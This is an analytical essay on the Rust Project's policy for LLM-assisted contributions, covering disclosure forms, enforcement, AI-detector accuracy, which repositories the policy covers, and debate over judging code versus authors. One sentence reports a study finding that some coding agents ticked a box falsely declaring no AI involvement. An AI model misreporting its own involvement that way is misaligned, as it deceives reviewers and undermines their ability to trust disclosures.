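The policy is best described as banning AI-written code by default, with exceptions that individual reviewers can agree to for non-critical work. It also bans AI-written comments, documentation and diagnostics, apart from trivial changes, translations and clearly marked quotations. It freely allows private use of AI.

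The version of the form without tick boxes is misleading about PR descriptions. It asks authors to disclose any part of the PR that an LLM generated, "including the PR description", which implies that disclosure is enough. An author could disclose an LLM-written description and still break the policy.

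## How can the rules be enforced when AI use cannot be proved?

Most of the policy's rules depend on how a contributor produced a text, which a reviewer usually cannot see. The Rust Project admits that many clauses are unenforceable. Their purpose is to "remove plausible deniability", so that contributors must either follow the rules or break them knowingly. Nelson writes that this "is not a bug". Because the duty to disclose is clear, moderators can identify a breach from what a contributor did, and consider intent only when choosing a response.

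### The comparison with money laundering

The policy links to an essay by McKenzie, *Money laundering and AML compliance*, for its reasoning. McKenzie calls money laundering a "process crime", which governments banned mainly because it makes other crimes harder to stop. US banks, for instance, must report cash transactions above $10,000. The report is almost no trouble for an honest customer. A criminal who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a separate crime, "structuring", even if nobody can show where the money came from.

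A companion essay, Bits about Money's *KYC and AML beyond the acronyms*, describes the mechanism closest to Rust's. Banks ask new customers for their occupation, so a drug dealer has to lie to get an account. The lie may itself be a serious crime, and the bank keeps a record of it for years. Prosecutors who would struggle to prove a complicated fraud may only need to show that the customer lied in writing.

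Ben, the invented newcomer whose agent changed the trait system, has a reason to hide the agent's work, because a reviewer would have to close his PR. Applied to him, the argument runs as follows:

1. Without a disclosure rule, Ben can submit the code and say nothing. If the agent's part comes out later, he can reply that he didn't know it mattered.
2. The published policy and the PR form tell him that it does matter.
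3. He must now disclose the agent's work, write the code himself, or mislead the reviewer.
4. If he misleads the reviewer and this comes out, moderators don't have to decide whether the code was bad or whether he meant any harm.

The fourth step is the weak point because somebody still has to show that Ben used an agent. Investigators can compare a bank customer's form with years of account records, but Rust's moderators cannot demand Ben's chat logs. The duty to declare LLM use means he cannot claim ignorance, but it doesn't make that use any easier to prove. Moderators would have to rely on a mistake, such as an agent's signature left on a commit in his own copy of the repository.

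Suppose Ben cares only about the consequences. He is better off hiding the agent if *b* > *p* × *c*, where *b* is what he gains by avoiding the rules, *p* is the chance of exposure and *c* is what he would lose if exposed. The duty to declare raises *c*, because he would look dishonest as well as careless, but it hardly changes *p*. If he thinks *p* is close to zero, the rule won't deter him. For newcomers, *c* is small anyway, since a first lie brings only a warning and they can open a new account if banned.

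The rule should work better on people who dislike lying or have a reputation in the project to lose. That probably includes many of the contributors who, in Nelson's view, sincerely believe they are helping. These motives don't restrain an agent working alone, and Yang and colleagues found that some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI was involved.

People can also break the rules by mistake. McKenzie notes that people have faced legal consequences for structuring without knowing it was a crime. Rust's equivalent would be a programmer who doesn't realise that an editor's completions count as LLM output. The policy protects this person by penalising only deliberate misrepresentation, but that gives Ben an excuse again, because he can say he thought the code no longer counted as the agent's once he had rewritten it.

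### What authors have to declare

How easily an author can deny using an LLM depends on which version of the Rust project's PR form they fill in. If the form has checkboxes, an author who used an LLM to create a change can deny it only by ticking a false statement. An author using the version without checkboxes can break the rule by ignoring the request to disclose, without saying anything false, so that version fits the policy's reasoning less well. However, the checkboxes cover only LLM-created changes, while the policy also requires authors to disclose machine translation and bugs found with an LLM.

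The forms are also milder than the Rust Project's guide for reviewers. The guide lets a reviewer close a PR without further questions if the author deleted the LLM question instead of answering it. The form with boxes warns only that a reviewer may ask questions.

The Rust Project's guide for authors gives two good examples of disclosing the extent and purpose of LLM use. In one, the author wrote three commits by hand after studying performance data. An LLM then reviewed them and noticed an unused field, which the author removed by hand. The policy doesn't require anyone to disclose a private review like this, so the example only shows how to write a disclosure. In the other, an LLM traced a caching fault to one instruction, searched the project's history to learn why somebody had added it, and made the fix. A reviewer can tell from either statement which decisions a person made. One of the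 bad examples is an automatic line that credits Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

During the review of jyn514's pull request, walterhpearce argued for such co-author lines. They would permanently record the model's name in the code's history, so the project could find and remove everything written by a model that turned out to be, say, maliciously manipulated. Nelson thought removal unrealistic because later changes build on earlier ones, and feared that outsiders would search the history years later for people to harass. The project can lock the discussion on a pull request, but Nelson knew of no way to moderate comments on a commit.

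Another member pointed out that Claude Code and Copilot add these lines by default but Codex does not, so the record would omit much of the LLM use. The Rust Project's instructions now forbid agents to add them. A PR's description normally goes into the history when the PR merges, but the form without boxes explains how to keep the disclosure out of it.

### Penalties, reports and harassment

| Situation | Response |
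|---|---|
| Minor breach | The reviewer explains what the author must change before a review |
| Major breach, or a PR that takes far more from reviewers than it offers | The reviewer closes the PR |
| "Obviously" LLM-created PR without disclosure | The reviewer may close it but has no duty to |
| The author denies using an LLM and the reviewer still has doubts | The reviewer reports the PR privately to the moderators |
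| The author deliberately lies about LLM use | The moderators give a warning, and may ban the author for repeated lies |
| Somebody harasses a contributor for using an LLM | The Code of Conduct applies, even if the policy bans that use |

Lying is the only breach of the LLM rules with a fixed penalty. Somebody who posts an LLM-written comment may have to rewrite it, but denying that an LLM wrote it risks a formal warning. This gives people a good reason to admit LLM use when a reviewer asks. The harassment rule also encourages disclosure, since few people would disclose LLM use if doing so led to harassment.

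Nelson asks reviewers to send their doubts to the moderators instead of accusing anyone. Reports are not meant as a penalty, and the moderators also want to see cases where the contributor turns out to be innocent.

McKenzie's essay shows how such a system can go wrong. Banks file reports on suspicious customers, and the authorities never read most of them. But many banks will close an ordinary customer's account after two reports. McKenzie describes an immigrant in Japan who tried to send a cousin about $600 for tuition. The man refused to supply documents, the bank refused the transfer, and he raised his voice and accused the staff of racial profiling. McKenzie thought the bank had very likely filed a report on him. McKenzie also finds it persuasive that these rules burden legitimate customers far out of proportion to their benefit, so the banking system that Rust's policy is modeled on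 is not a proven success. Rust's moderators would repeat the banks' mistake if they treated several unproved reports about one person as proof.

### "Style is not evidence"

The policy tells reviewers not to "play detective". It warns that false suspicion falls most heavily on those who write in a second language, explain at great length or are neurodivergent.

The reviewers' guide nevertheless lists signs of an "obviously" LLM-created PR. The description may not match the code, may give the exact test commands the author ran, or may report useless checks such as `git diff --check`. Answers to a reviewer with the same faults also count.

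Some of these signs are easier to defend than others. A description of code that isn't there is a good reason to close a PR, whoever wrote it. Reporting `git diff --check` as a test suggests that the author doesn't know what the command does, though a confused beginner might do the same. But a careful newcomer might list the exact tests, especially one used to projects that ask for it, and so might someone who tends to over-explain. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of agent instruction files, found that 27.2% of those with rules on PR descriptions required a test plan or evidence of testing. This explains why agents write such lists, but it also shows many maintainers want them. In Rust they are unwelcome because the automated tests run anyway.

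The guide's suggested closing message says publicly that the PR "appears to be LLM-generated", which is the kind of accusation Nelson asks reviewers to avoid. A reviewer could instead write "the description doesn't match the code". That is easier to check and doesn't insult an author who worked without an LLM. The list of signs is also public, so anyone who wants to hide LLM use can delete the telltale lines before posting.

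### Could software settle it?

The evidence that AI detectors work on code is poor. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors on human and AI solutions to 18 programming problems. Two of them labelled almost everything AI-generated, so they were right half the time. General-purpose LLMs varied widely on the same code. GPT-5-mini was right in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on which AI system had written the code, but it did worse when told to examine the code's features first. Gemini 3 Flash was right only 8% of the time on one system's code, which is so far below chance that I suspect a scoring error.

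 The sample was also small, came from older systems, and included neither Rust nor code that a person and an LLM had written together.

Detectors for prose range from useless to quite good. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic texts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The share of texts labelled as AI ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Corrections by a human editor raised Fast-DetectGPT's error rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

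The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against non-native writers comes from a 2023 study. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that seven detectors in that study wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays, and warns that the result may not hold for current systems. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT. The rates rose when the researchers also counted texts labelled "mixed". Rust would have to count those texts because its definition includes LLM text that a person has edited.

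There is less evidence about neurodivergent writers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested a detector from 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The policy's warning is sensible, but this study supports it only weakly, because the gap is small, the detector is obsolete, and the researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in.

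Even a good detector would flag some text written by people. Suppose an LLM wrote 100 of 1,000 PR descriptions and nobody disclosed it. A detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 900 would flag nine human-written descriptions, or one in eleven of all those it flagged. With Fast-DetectGPT's error rate of 25.2%, it would wrongly flag about 227. A strong result on a long issue might justify a private question from a moderator, but not a penalty by itself.

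### Do people disclose?

Without reliable detection, the policy depends on people's willingness to declare their LLM use. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) searched PRs from January to September 2026 for disclosures. Eight scientific Python projects all asked for disclosure in their PR forms, but the median share of PRs with one was 4.56%. Among 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which asked, the median was 0.43%.

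These figures don't show how many people hid their AI use, because nobody knows how many of the PRs involved AI. Missing co-author lines don't show this either. In the census of instruction files, 7.4% of those with rules on commit messages prohibited crediting AI, and 3.5% required it.

Authors disclose more in some settings. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 40% of papers accepted at one computer science conference and 64% of those submitted to another, both of which had disclosure policies. The most common statements were about polishing text and editing code, uses that the researchers they surveyed thought needed disclosure less. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) likewise concluded that developers volunteer the information when doing so has little downside for them.

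Reviewers may think less of an author who discloses AI use. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A label disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, while a junior job title lowered both. But 97.8% of these engineers used AI to write code, and the study did not check whether they noticed the label. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who had not adopted AI accounted for the lower ratings, and Rust has both reviewers who use AI and reviewers who do not.

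Disclosure also has formal consequences in rust-lang/rust. An author who declares LLM-created code has to find a willing reviewer and avoid soundness-critical code, while one who conceals it gets a reviewer automatically. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the contributor with more than 100 PRs complained that the community now felt justified in sending such work to the "slop" queue. The project can do little to make detection more likely, but it can make disclosure easier, above all by quickly finding reviewers for people who disclose.

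## Which code and which teams does the policy cover?

The Rust Project's policy applies only to work that belongs both to rust-lang/rust and to one of the five ratifying teams or their subteams. Other Rust repositories and teams can set their own rules. For example, tidy and Clippy both sit in the `src/tools` folder of rust-lang/rust, but the policy covers only fixes to tidy, which belongs to the repository. Clippy's team develops its code elsewhere and copies it in.

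### How outside code gets in

The Rust project keeps its code in several repositories, although a single one would be simpler in some ways. Beránek and Jung (2026) explain why in *How Josh helps Rust manage code across multiple repositories*. The compiler's repository is large, its automated tests are slow, and its procedures suit the compiler team, while the teams behind the developer tools review changes and track bugs differently. A team with its own repository can also let a new maintainer merge changes to one tool without giving them merge access to "all of Rust".

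The main repository still needs the tools' code because its build system produces the versions that programmers install through Rustup, Rust's installer, and because some tools rely on compiler internals that can change at any time. *Using external repositories*, a chapter of the Rust Project's dev guide, describes three ways to bring in outside code.

A submodule is a pointer to one saved version, or commit, of another repository. For Cargo, for example, rust-lang/rust records the repository's address and a commit identifier, and Git fetches the files from there. Someone who wants to change Cargo opens a PR in rust-lang/cargo, where Cargo's maintainers review it. The change reaches rust-lang/rust when another PR updates the pointer. In late August 2026, the Rust Project's list of submodules also included LLVM, GCC, several of Rust's manuals, and `backtrace`, a library that lists the function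 calls leading up to a crash.

A subtree is a full copy of another repository, including its history, which maintainers periodically synchronise with the original. Clippy, rust-analyzer, rustfmt (which formats code) and Miri (which runs Rust programs in a way that can detect undefined behaviour) are all subtrees. Subtrees suit tools that depend on the compiler's internals. Suppose a developer renames an internal function that Clippy calls. If Clippy were a submodule, the developer would have to merge the compiler change, fix Clippy in its own repository, and then open another PR to move the pointer, and Clippy might not build in the meantime. With a subtree, the developer can change the compiler and the copy of Clippy in one PR, and a maintainer later carries the Clippy edit back to the original. The guide asks people to send other improvements to the tool's own repository, where its team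 reviews them.

The dev guide is a subtree, so the policy's ban on LLM-created documentation does not cover the project's advice there on using LLMs. The ban also does not cover the policy's own text, which is in rust-forge.

The build can also download packages from crates.io. The guide recommends this for libraries that other Rust programmers might use, such as `rustc-rayon`, which helps the compiler do several things at once. The standard library's `HashMap`, which stores values under keys, has long been a wrapper around another such package, `hashbrown`. rust-lang/rust records each package's name, version and checksum, but not its code. The package's own maintainers review that code, and they need not belong to the Rust project.

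### What rules apply to the excluded code?

Several of the teams and projects that maintain this code have rules of their own:

| Component | How it enters | AI-written code | AI-written documentation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy | Subtree | Same conditions as in rust-lang/rust | Banned, apart from trivial changes | Required |
| Miri | Subtree | Only if a maintainer has agreed to mentor the author | Banned | Required |
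| rust-analyzer | Subtree | Allowed, except on some beginners' issues | No specific rule | Requested |
| LLVM | Submodule | Allowed once the contributor has read and reviewed it, except on beginners' issues | Allowed on the same terms | Expected for substantial amounts |

Clippy's *LLM Usage* adopts the rust-lang/rust policy, including any later amendments, with "rust-lang/rust-clippy" in place of "rust-lang/rust" and the Clippy team in place of the ratifying teams. The "non-critical" condition is harder to apply to Clippy because Clippy gives advice about programs. A mistake in it cannot make rustc accept an unsound program, though a bad suggestion could lead a programmer to introduce a bug. The Clippy team plans to define its critical areas more precisely over time, using whatever tooling rust-lang/rust adopts to mark its own critical areas.

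Miri's *Contribution Guide* allows an author to submit LLM-generated code only if a Miri maintainer has already agreed to mentor them. The PR must name the mentor, who also reviews it. Miri has no list of forbidden areas and no special testing standard for such code, which leaves much to the mentor's judgment. For translation, Miri recommends a dedicated service such as DeepL, because its maintainers think a general-purpose LLM is more likely to alter the meaning.

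rust-analyzer's policy is looser. Its maintainers based it on the policy of uv, a package manager for Python, and they let people use AI to write code if they understand the result and can explain it in their own words. An older rust-analyzer text did not ask for disclosure. The version on the main branch on 1 September 2026 does, though rust-analyzer only "kindly" asks for it. The instructions for coding agents that accompany it, which the Rust Project also has in its copy, are firmer. They tell agents that the human contributor "must" disclose AI use "as required by the policy". Taken literally, the policy requires nothing, but a contributor would be unwise to rely on that.

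The current version also adds two restrictions. Under one, contributors may not have AI write code for issues labeled both `E-easy` and `E-has-instructions`, although they may use it to understand the code. Maintainers could usually fix such an issue faster than they can write the instructions, but they write them so that newcomers can learn.

The other restriction concerns analysis, the part of rust-analyzer that works out what a program's names, types and macros mean. Anyone who uses AI on a change there must cite the corresponding code in rustc and, unless the connection is obvious, explain how the change follows from that code. This applies even if the AI only analysed the bug and a person wrote the fix, which in rust-lang/rust would count as private use. rust-analyzer has to produce the same results as rustc, and its maintainers think it is almost impossible to get this right by guessing.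 A citation is more useful to reviewers than a disclosure because they can check the change against the cited code.

LLVM is a separate project, and compilers for many other languages use it. Rust builds from its own copy, on a branch named after LLVM 23.1. LLVM's AI policy in that release lets contributors use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything an LLM generated before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. They should label substantial amounts of generated content, to help reviewers rather than to record which parts of LLVM are AI-written. Agents may not act in LLVM's spaces without human approval, and nobody may use AI to fix a "good first issue".

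The LLVM project's "golden rule" is that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review. Maintainers can label a PR that falls short "extractive". LLVM cites a PR that included a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning, as a good example. Such a proof gives the reviewer evidence of correctness that does not depend on trusting the author. LLVM lists the Rust compiler team's draft on burdensome PRs among its influences, so the two projects started from much the same complaint, though they reached different rules.

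Rust's policy leaves Cargo and rustfmt to their own teams. Cargo's charter makes its volunteers responsible for how Cargo operates and evolves. Nelson still wants a project-wide policy, partly to set expectations for repositories without an explicit policy and for chats and forums.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose Ben gives up on changing rustc's trait system and has his agent improve type inference in rust-analyzer instead. He discloses the agent's work and cites the matching code in rustc, and a maintainer merges the change. Another maintainer later synchronises the two repositories by opening a PR in rust-lang/rust that contains Ben's change and many others. This PR does not need a pre-arranged reviewer who accepts LLM-created code or have to meet the "non-critical" condition. That is reasonable because a mistake in Ben's code would make an editor show the wrong type, but rustc would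 still check the program before anyone ran it.

The tick-box version of the Rust project's PR form includes the statement "I did not use an LLM to create a change in this PR". The maintainer who ran the synchronisation can truthfully tick it, even though the PR contains LLM-created code. The project could avoid this confusion by exempting synchronisations from the question, and could also state whether they count towards the circuit breaker.

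Suppose Ana edits the copy of Clippy in rust-lang/rust to make one of its warnings more precise. Because the change concerns only Clippy, her coding agent should refuse to edit that copy, and a reviewer should send her to Clippy's own repository. The same rules apply there, but she will need a willing reviewer from Clippy's team.

Some edits to Clippy belong in rust-lang/rust, such as a fix needed because of a compiler change. The dev guide asks the author to include both in one PR. The policy then covers the compiler part and Clippy's version of the policy covers the Clippy part, so the author can follow one set of rules. If the fix were to rust-analyzer instead, the author could have an LLM write it without finding a reviewer in advance, but could not do the same for the compiler change in the same PR. Miri shares much of its code with rustc, and its guide tells people to work in rust-lang/rust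 when a change affects both.

The policy has no rule for mixed PRs. Applying the policy to the whole PR would be simplest, since a reviewer in rust-lang/rust has to deal with all of it. The agent instructions also forbid edits to the copies, even for a repair that should go in the same PR according to the dev guide, so authors who use agents would have to make that repair by hand.

The third case involves a package from crates.io. Suppose the compiler uses a small sorting library whose maintainer has an agent rewrite it and publishes the result as version 2.1. rust-lang/rust keeps building with version 2.0 until someone opens a PR to update the library. Cargo fills in the new version number and checksum, so the PR may change only a few lines, none of them LLM-created. The policy covers those lines but not the thousands of lines of library code they bring in.

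The reviewer does not see the library's code in the PR, and the library's maintainer does not have to tell the Rust project how they wrote it. A careful reviewer could compare the two releases, ask the maintainer about the rewrite, or stay with version 2.0. The LLM policy requires none of this, even if the library contains `unsafe` code.

### Lint names, language documents and Foundation staff

Text stored directly in rust-lang/rust can also be out of scope if it belongs to a team that did not ratify the policy. The policy's two examples are the language team, which decides how the Rust language should work, and the edition team, which prepares the optional packages of language changes that Rust introduces every few years.

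This produces a fine distinction in the case of lints, which are checks for suspicious code that programmers can switch on or off by name. If a program never uses a variable called `total`, rustc prints something like this:

```text
warning: unused variable: `total`
help: if this is intentional, prefix it with an underscore: `_total`
note: `#[warn(unused_variables)]` on by default
```

An LLM may invent the name of a new compiler lint (`unused_variables` is an example of a lint name), presumably because the language team is responsible for names, but a person has to write the warning and the help text. The distinction makes some sense because a name is only a few words long and usually follows a convention, while the message has to explain the problem to someone who may not understand what they did wrong. The position is less clear for Clippy, whose team interprets "diagnostics" as generally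 including everything the tool shows to users, which includes lint names.

The policy also exempts the language team's proposals, documentation and style guide. It exempts the team's tracking issues, which record progress on unfinished features, and its stabilisation reports, which argue for releasing a finished feature to all users. Documentation and diagnostics elsewhere in the repository may quote any of these directly, so a compiler error could include an LLM-written sentence from the language documentation without breaking the policy.

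Stabilisation reports show how hard it is to separate the teams' work. Authors often put the report in the description of the PR that makes the feature available. The language team judges the report, and the compiler team reviews the code. The policy bans LLM-created PR descriptions but exempts stabilisation reports, and it has no rule for text that is both. The exemption presumably takes priority, because otherwise it would achieve little. But a compiler reviewer might then have to read LLM prose in a PR description, which the policy is supposed to prevent.

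The Rust Foundation's *Internal AI Usage Policy* (2026) is separate from these rules. Since 4 May 2026, it has applied to employees and contractors of the Foundation, a non-profit that supports Rust. It does not apply to people contributing to the Rust project. Staff may use AI to help write code and documentation if a person reviews the result, and they should disclose AI involvement beyond light editing. They must also respect the AI rules of any community they contribute to, so an employee could have an LLM help draft a page for the Foundation's website but would have to write a doc-comment for the standard library personally.

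### Is the scope too narrow?

In the pull request, jyn514 explained that the subtrees did not have the same moderation problems as rust-lang/rust, so rules for them were less urgent. The other reasons were that the compiler is held to a higher standard of correctness than Clippy and that the Rust project had failed to agree on project-wide rules.

In *Add contribution policy for AI-generated work*, traviscross (2026) proposed rules for "all Project spaces" on the same day that jyn514 opened the narrower pull request. traviscross's proposal had closed by June, while clarfonthey's stricter one was still open.

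The argument about moderation is weaker because jyn514 gave no figures, and Clippy, Miri and rust-analyzer now all have rules on AI. Strict rules in rust-lang/rust might also lead some LLM users to contribute to the tools instead. jyn514 acknowledged that a single policy would make it easier to move a tool's code into the main repository later. With separate policies, the main repository could take in code that its own rules would have excluded.

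Clippy is also a poor example of a team that needs different rules, since its maintainers chose the same ones. rust-analyzer is a better example because its maintainers accept more AI-written code but require a kind of evidence that would make no sense for rustc, which doesn't have to imitate another compiler.

A more serious objection is that excluded code still ships with Rust. Someone who installs Rust gets Cargo and a compiler that relies on LLVM, and the `wcslen` failure on UEFI came from an LLVM optimisation. The policy covers much of the standard library, but not `backtrace`, which is a submodule, or three other parts, which are subtrees. `compiler-builtins` supplies basic routines, such as arithmetic that some processors cannot do directly. `stdarch` gives programs access to special processor instructions, and `portable-simd` lets them perform one operation on several values at once.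 As elsewhere in the library, a mistake in their `unsafe` code can make safe programs unsound. The policy does not stop Ben from submitting `unsafe` code that his agent wrote for `stdarch`, even though it bars him from submitting the agent's change to the trait system.

The policy's boundary is mostly in the right place if the goal is to protect reviewers' time, which is what Nelson's three complaints are about. Other people review the excluded code, and they can decide how much LLM-created work to accept. But the "non-critical" condition exists to protect users from unsound code, and the boundary makes little sense for that purpose because a memory error does the same damage whichever repository it came from.

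The Rust project cannot set LLVM's rules and can only postpone an update or apply its own fix. It has more control over `compiler-builtins`, `stdarch` and `portable-simd`, because all three are in the rust-lang organisation. Their maintainers could apply the "non-critical" condition there with a page as short as Clippy's, without reopening the argument about the whole project. Packages from crates.io need a different safeguard, because many of their maintainers don't have to tell the Rust project how they work. Before updating a package that contains `unsafe` code, a reviewer could read the changes to that code, whether a person or an LLM wrote them.

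## Should a contribution be judged on the code alone?

People who install Rust get the code and never meet its author, so a correct, fast and readable patch serves them equally well whether a person or an LLM wrote it. This is the simplest argument against the policy, and some very experienced contributors make it.

### The case for judging the result

One contributor who objected to the policy in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* had more than 100 PRs and had been part of the Rust community since before the 1.0 release in 2015. They sympathised with reviewers who have to deal with careless work, but argued that the policy creates a "presumption of inferiority" around LLM-assisted work and that reviewers should judge each contribution on its merits. They said LLMs let them submit better work than they could before.

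The one participant who answered them directly pointed out that they had managed without LLMs for over a decade. This doesn't answer the argument, because a person's ability to work without a tool doesn't show how good their work with it is.

Some members had made a similar case in February. In the Rust Project's collected comments, traviscross wrote that the best models had become "too good to ignore" in the previous two or three months. Before that, finding their mistakes had taken longer than doing the work by hand. Now the results depended on how well people prepared the problem and checked the answer. traviscross thought that many members were relying on outdated experience, since the newest models were expensive and took practice to use well. nikomatsakis felt "empowered" to take on almost any problem, though this sometimes meant throwing out the AI's code and starting again. Turbo87,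 of the crates.io team, called AI a multiplier that let people who did good work do better work in the same time, but also let people who produced garbage produce it "at scale".

If they are right, the author's skill matters more than the tool, and a rule about the tool restricts the wrong thing. But the forum contributor's claim about quality is only a personal estimate, and developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

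A reviewer also can't see all of a patch's quality by reading it. scottmcm, a compiler team member, pointed out that Rust's type checks give little protection in the parts of rustc that optimise and translate programs. Tests don't solve this either. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, nikomatsakis (2026) is enthusiastic about agents but says that the first few tests of their work often seem great and the next goes "completely bonkers" because the agent had missed the logic. So a reviewer who cares only about the code still has a reason to ask who wrote it and what they know. The answer would usually favour somebody with 100 good PRs.

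### A program also exists in people's heads

In February, Nicholas Nethercote of the compiler team predicted that people would say "Judge the code, not the coder", and he rejected that argument. In comments that nikomatsakis put near the top of the summary, Nethercote argued that an open-source project is also a community of people who are committed to it and share an understanding of what the program does and why.

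Nethercote took part of this from "Programming as Theory Building", an essay by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. By Nethercote's account, Naur held that a program exists both as source code and as mental models in its programmers' minds, and that the models matter at least as much. A programmer needs a good model, as well as the source code, to change the program well. When the original developers leave, the program is in a worse state even if the code hasn't changed. Their successors have to build a new model, which may differ from the old one.

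Suppose a function in a compiler sorts a list of names before writing them to a file. Without the sort, the order would vary from run to run, and two builds of the same program would produce different files. Nothing that reads the file needs the names in order, and a year later someone removes the sort to make the compiler faster. Every test passes. A programmer who had worked out why the sort was necessary would object, but if an LLM added it and the author never asked why, nobody knows that removing it causes a problem.

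A comment or a test would protect this line. traviscross made the related point that models work badly without good documentation, and that they need the same things written down that newcomers have long needed. But people rarely write down everything they know about a program, partly because they don't realise what others will miss.

Nethercote also complained about quality. In February 2026, after a week of reviewing Rust code from the latest models, Nethercote found it reasonable in small pieces but very odd at any larger scale. Better models may make this complaint obsolete, but Naur's argument would still apply, because an author can submit flawless code without having a mental model of it.

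Nadrieril, another compiler team member, said that besides code, the project builds a group of people "who come back, who learn, who share their understanding". Merging an LLM-generated PR gives the project working code but contributes nothing to the other "feedback cycles that make the project alive". In one such cycle, a reviewer explains why the compiler avoids a pattern. The PR's author applies this in their next PR, explains it to someone else a year later, and perhaps finds a case where the advice is wrong. An LLM doesn't carry the lesson into its next conversation unless someone writes it down.

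RalfJung worried about where future reviewers would come from. Reviewers put so much time into newcomers' PRs partly to train them, hoping that some will stay and become reviewers themselves. If an author forwards every question to an agent, the reviewer is in effect using the agent "with a terrible UI" and isn't training anyone.

The policy is in line with Nethercote's view, since it does not allow LLM use that risks "losing our shared social and technical understanding of the project". Nelson adds that contributing to Rust partly means joining the community and working with the people already there.

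### Which arguments apply to an expert?

The argument from community combines several claims, and some of them hardly apply to the contributor with 100 PRs:

| Claim | Passing newcomer | Long-standing expert |
|---|---|---|
| The author doesn't understand the code | Often true, and hard for a reviewer to check | Usually false in areas they know |
| Review no longer trains a future reviewer | True if they relay the questions to an LLM | Mostly irrelevant, because they already have the training |
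| The author won't be there to maintain the code | True, but just as true of handwritten code | Usually false |
| LLM use weakens the author's own knowledge | They may never acquire it | Possible, and costly for the project |
| Somebody still has to review the code | True | True |

Taken alone, the third claim would also count against anyone who sends one patch and leaves, since they take their mental model with them, and Rust has always accepted such patches. Using an LLM makes a difference while the contributor is working on the patch, because someone who writes a fix by hand learns something about the compiler and occasionally stays.

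Reviewing a newcomer's work can be worth the time even if they later leave the project. When an early draft of a contribution policy described review as an investment in people who would help Rust, yaahc, a project member, objected that this sounded self-serving. yaahc was happy for contributors to use what they had learnt in their own projects or at work. But a contributor who only passed messages between the reviewer and an LLM has learnt little to use elsewhere.

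The fourth claim matters most for experts. blyxyas, of the Clippy team, used a Copilot extension for about three months and afterwards could not review as fast or fix bugs with the same clarity. Jieyou Xu finds it hard to form a mental model of code that they didn't write. Nadrieril has enjoyed using LLMs for some kinds of code, but feels their brain "become lazier" on any project where they have done so. If this is common, the people who understand Rust's code best could come to understand it less, and this might go unnoticed for some time because their PRs would still look good. But these are three people's impressions, and an expert who designs a change and has an LLM write the code probably loses less understanding than one who accepts a finished patch.

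Experts may also overestimate how well they check generated code. Nethercote thought that supervising an LLM closely could work for a senior developer with "iron discipline", but that few people have it and everyone's vigilance fades. epage, another participant, added that code review is poorly suited to catching small errors. Its main purposes are to spread good practice and to make sure more than one or two people know the code. An author who uses an LLM is the first reviewer of its code, and has to look for the small errors that reviewers tend to miss.

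The community argument is therefore a good reason to require contributors to understand what they submit, but a much weaker reason to distrust a proven expert's code because an LLM generated it. The main reasons to restrict experts are reviewers' limited time and the possibility that expertise fades.

### Any tool, if the author understands the work

A middle position is that contributors may use any tool they like if they understand the result and can explain it. In February, traviscross wanted every contributor to have "a detailed personal theory" of why their PR was correct and to take responsibility for every line. traviscross then proposed two versions of this as project-wide rules.

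*Add be present contribution policy* (traviscross, 2026), or RFC 3936, opened on 25 March as a proposal to ban "low-effort" contributions. traviscross and Jieyou Xu had agreed on the wording, which required contributors to put in as much effort as the review would take, understand and answer for their work, and treat reviewers with compassion. traviscross immediately asked the leadership council to begin a final comment period, because an earlier version had already reached that stage elsewhere. kobzol objected that a 30-line text covering the entire project needed proper discussion first. Another member, m-ou-se, cancelled the request the next day because there was clearly no consensus yet.

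kobzol also disliked the word "low-effort", since fixing a typo takes little effort and is still welcome. steffahn, a moderator, found a more serious difficulty. Many people would honestly believe that they had understood and checked an LLM's code, and would still submit work that wasn't worth a reviewer's time. steffahn therefore wanted contributions to be the author's own work. kobzol proposed banning fully generated PRs, on the grounds that people who can improve generated code, or at least alter it without breaking it, have shown some understanding of it. traviscross replied that a model may get a fix of a few lines right at the first attempt, or an author may send a larger change back for many rounds of correction. Both PRs would be fully generated, and both seemed acceptable if the author had checked them carefully.

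Members also disagreed about how large the problem was. nikomatsakis had counted about two to four PRs a week on which moderators took action. traviscross had expected more, but compared the effect on moderators to a constant drip. apiraino answered that the count left out the time members spend reporting suspicious PRs, discussing them and dealing with appeals. It also left out bug reports. The count is still the most direct figure available for Rust, and it makes the "deluge" in jyn514's pull request sound exaggerated.

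yaahc described a case that a rule about effort could not have settled. A member had used an LLM on a post for the project's blog, after spending many hours on it with colleagues. yaahc had seen no complaints about the content. But the LLM's part was noticeable, so some readers assumed that the whole post was slop and didn't read it, and some project members wanted it retracted. yaahc didn't blame them, because people have to decide what is worth reading before they can judge its quality. Under the RFC, yaahc feared, reviewers would have to study anything that looked like slop closely enough to prove that it was.

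At the end of March, traviscross rewrote the proposal around the idea that contributors should "be present", meaning personally engaged with their work and its reviewers. apiraino doubted that this was as clear as "don't spam". On 17 April, traviscross opened RFC 3950, which replaced the general principles with five specific bans. Contributors could not submit AI-generated work that they had taken no real part in creating, had not checked carefully, had no reason to believe they understood, or could not explain to a reviewer. They also could not feed a reviewer's questions to an AI tool and post its answers.

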